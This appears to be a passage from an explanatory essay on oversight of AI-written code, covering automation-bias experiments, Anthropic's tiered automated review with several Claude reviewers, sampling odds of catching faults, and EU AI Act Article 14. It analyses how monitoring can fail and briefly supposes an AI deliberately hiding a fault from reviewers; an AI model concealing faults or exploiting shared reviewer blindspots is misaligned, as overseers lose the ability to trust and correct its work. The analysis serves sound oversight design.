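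People can also learn from seeing the automation fail. In a 2008 experiment with a simulated life-support system, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey let some participants experience wrong diagnoses during training and told the others only that the aid could be wrong. Those who had seen it fail checked significantly more of the readings needed to verify a diagnosis before accepting it, but this didn't stop them from following wrong advice later. Seeded faults would give code reviewers this kind of experience, provided somebody tells them afterwards what they missed.

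People rely less on an AI's answer when they have to think before seeing it. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in 2021 with 199 people who were choosing ingredients to make meals healthier. Some had to decide for themselves first, and others had to wait for the AI's suggestion or ask for it. People followed fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than with ones that showed the suggestion and an explanation immediately, though they still followed some. They liked the most helpful designs least. A code-hosting platform could similarly hide the AI review until Owen has written down his own concerns, though he would probably find this irritating.

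People did much worse after 50 prompts in Anthropic's test, which suggests asking for their approval less often. Anthropic's users also reject 39% of Claude's plans, compared with 3% of individual commands. They may well pay more attention to plans, because plans are less frequent and let them see what Claude is about to do. But users can reject a plan because they prefer a different one, so the 39% is not evidence that they catch more faults.

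### Should every change need a person's approval?

A company could respond to low detection rates by having people approve fewer changes. Anthropic has done this. Clinton explains that the company sorts its code into risk tiers to decide where Claude may review and merge changes.

Several AI reviewers, each with a narrow task and its own information about past incidents, examine every pull request. A new reviewer starts in "shadow mode", where a person must approve its comments until the team trusts it. The system logs every automated approval with the reasons, and people check a sample weighted towards riskier changes. Separate tests check for breaches of basic rules, such as the rule that would have kept the bookshop's invoices private, and can trigger a manual review.

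The main argument for this arrangement is that reviewers have limited attention, and requiring them to approve every change leaves little for each one. If the shop stopped sending Owen changes to button colours, he would have more time for customers' records. Automated checks can also be better than tired people. In Anthropic's experiment, people refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated check let through. Requiring both the check and a person to approve each command would have raised the detection rate from 89.0% to 89.6%, but it would have interrupted everyone constantly.

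Clinton also reports that Intercom, which approves some changes automatically, doubled how often it released software while downtime from faulty changes fell by 35%. This shows that a company can automate some approvals without an obvious disaster, although Intercom may have improved its tests and monitoring at the same time.

The arrangement depends on putting each change in the right tier. If a risk model like Meta's rated the invoice feature safe, nobody would have even a poor chance of noticing the leak before the merge.

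It also relies on the AI reviewers failing in different ways. Clinton says that they "do not share biases and blindspots" because each has a separate task. Separate tasks and information should help, but several instances of Claude may still overlook the same things, including whatever the instance that wrote the code overlooked. Seeding the code with known faults could settle whether they do. If three reviewers each missed 20% of the faults independently, fewer than 1% of the faults would get past all three. A much higher rate would indicate a shared weakness.

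Checking a sample of merged changes can expose a serious breakdown but will probably miss a modest decline. Suppose the bookshop merges 800 changes a year automatically, and Owen reads a random 40 of them and catches 60% of the faults they contain. He has about a 21% chance of finding at least one fault if 1% of the changes are faulty, and about a 92% chance if 10% are. Weighting the sample towards risky changes would improve his odds, but the shop would have to correct for the weighting to estimate its overall fault rate. Because he reads changes only after they are merged, any leak he found would already have begun.

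Bodkin and colleagues raise the more fundamental objection that AI review is no substitute for human understanding until someone has shown it to be adequate. They quote Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, who describes the stage Anthropic is moving towards as one where people "steer by intent and monitor by exception". Working that way could also deprive the company's most critical reviewers of the practice they need.

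These objections are strongest where a fault would be irreversible or where an AI might deliberately hide one. Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live infrastructure. For low-risk changes, it is fair to compare AI reviewers with the detection rate that human reviewers actually achieve, which may be no better than Nadia's. A company that has tested both its people and its AI reviewers on the same planted faults can use the results to decide where human review is worth the time. It could also report more honestly by stating which changes a person approved and how good that person is at catching faults.

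### What European law requires

The European Union's 2024 AI Act, unusually for a law, mentions automation bias by name. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely too much on its output.

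Article 14 covers only high-risk systems, such as those that companies use to select job applicants or that serve as safety components in certain regulated products. A coding agent isn't high-risk simply because it writes code, so the bookshop could let its agents merge all their code unread without breaching the article. Even when a company uses an agent to build a hiring system, the article concerns the people who will oversee the finished system and has no specific rule on who approves the agent's pull requests.

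Most of the Act's rules for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postpones them to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

Bodkin and colleagues observe that Article 14 doesn't specify how much overseers have to understand. It also doesn't set a minimum detection rate. Awareness of automation bias is a modest requirement too, because in the flight simulator a warning about both kinds of error reduced commission errors but didn't change the rate of omission errors.

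The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have verified it separately. This is a better rule than having them check it together, since the pairs in the simulator did no better than people working alone. But if both start from the system's proposed match, they may still make the same mistakes.
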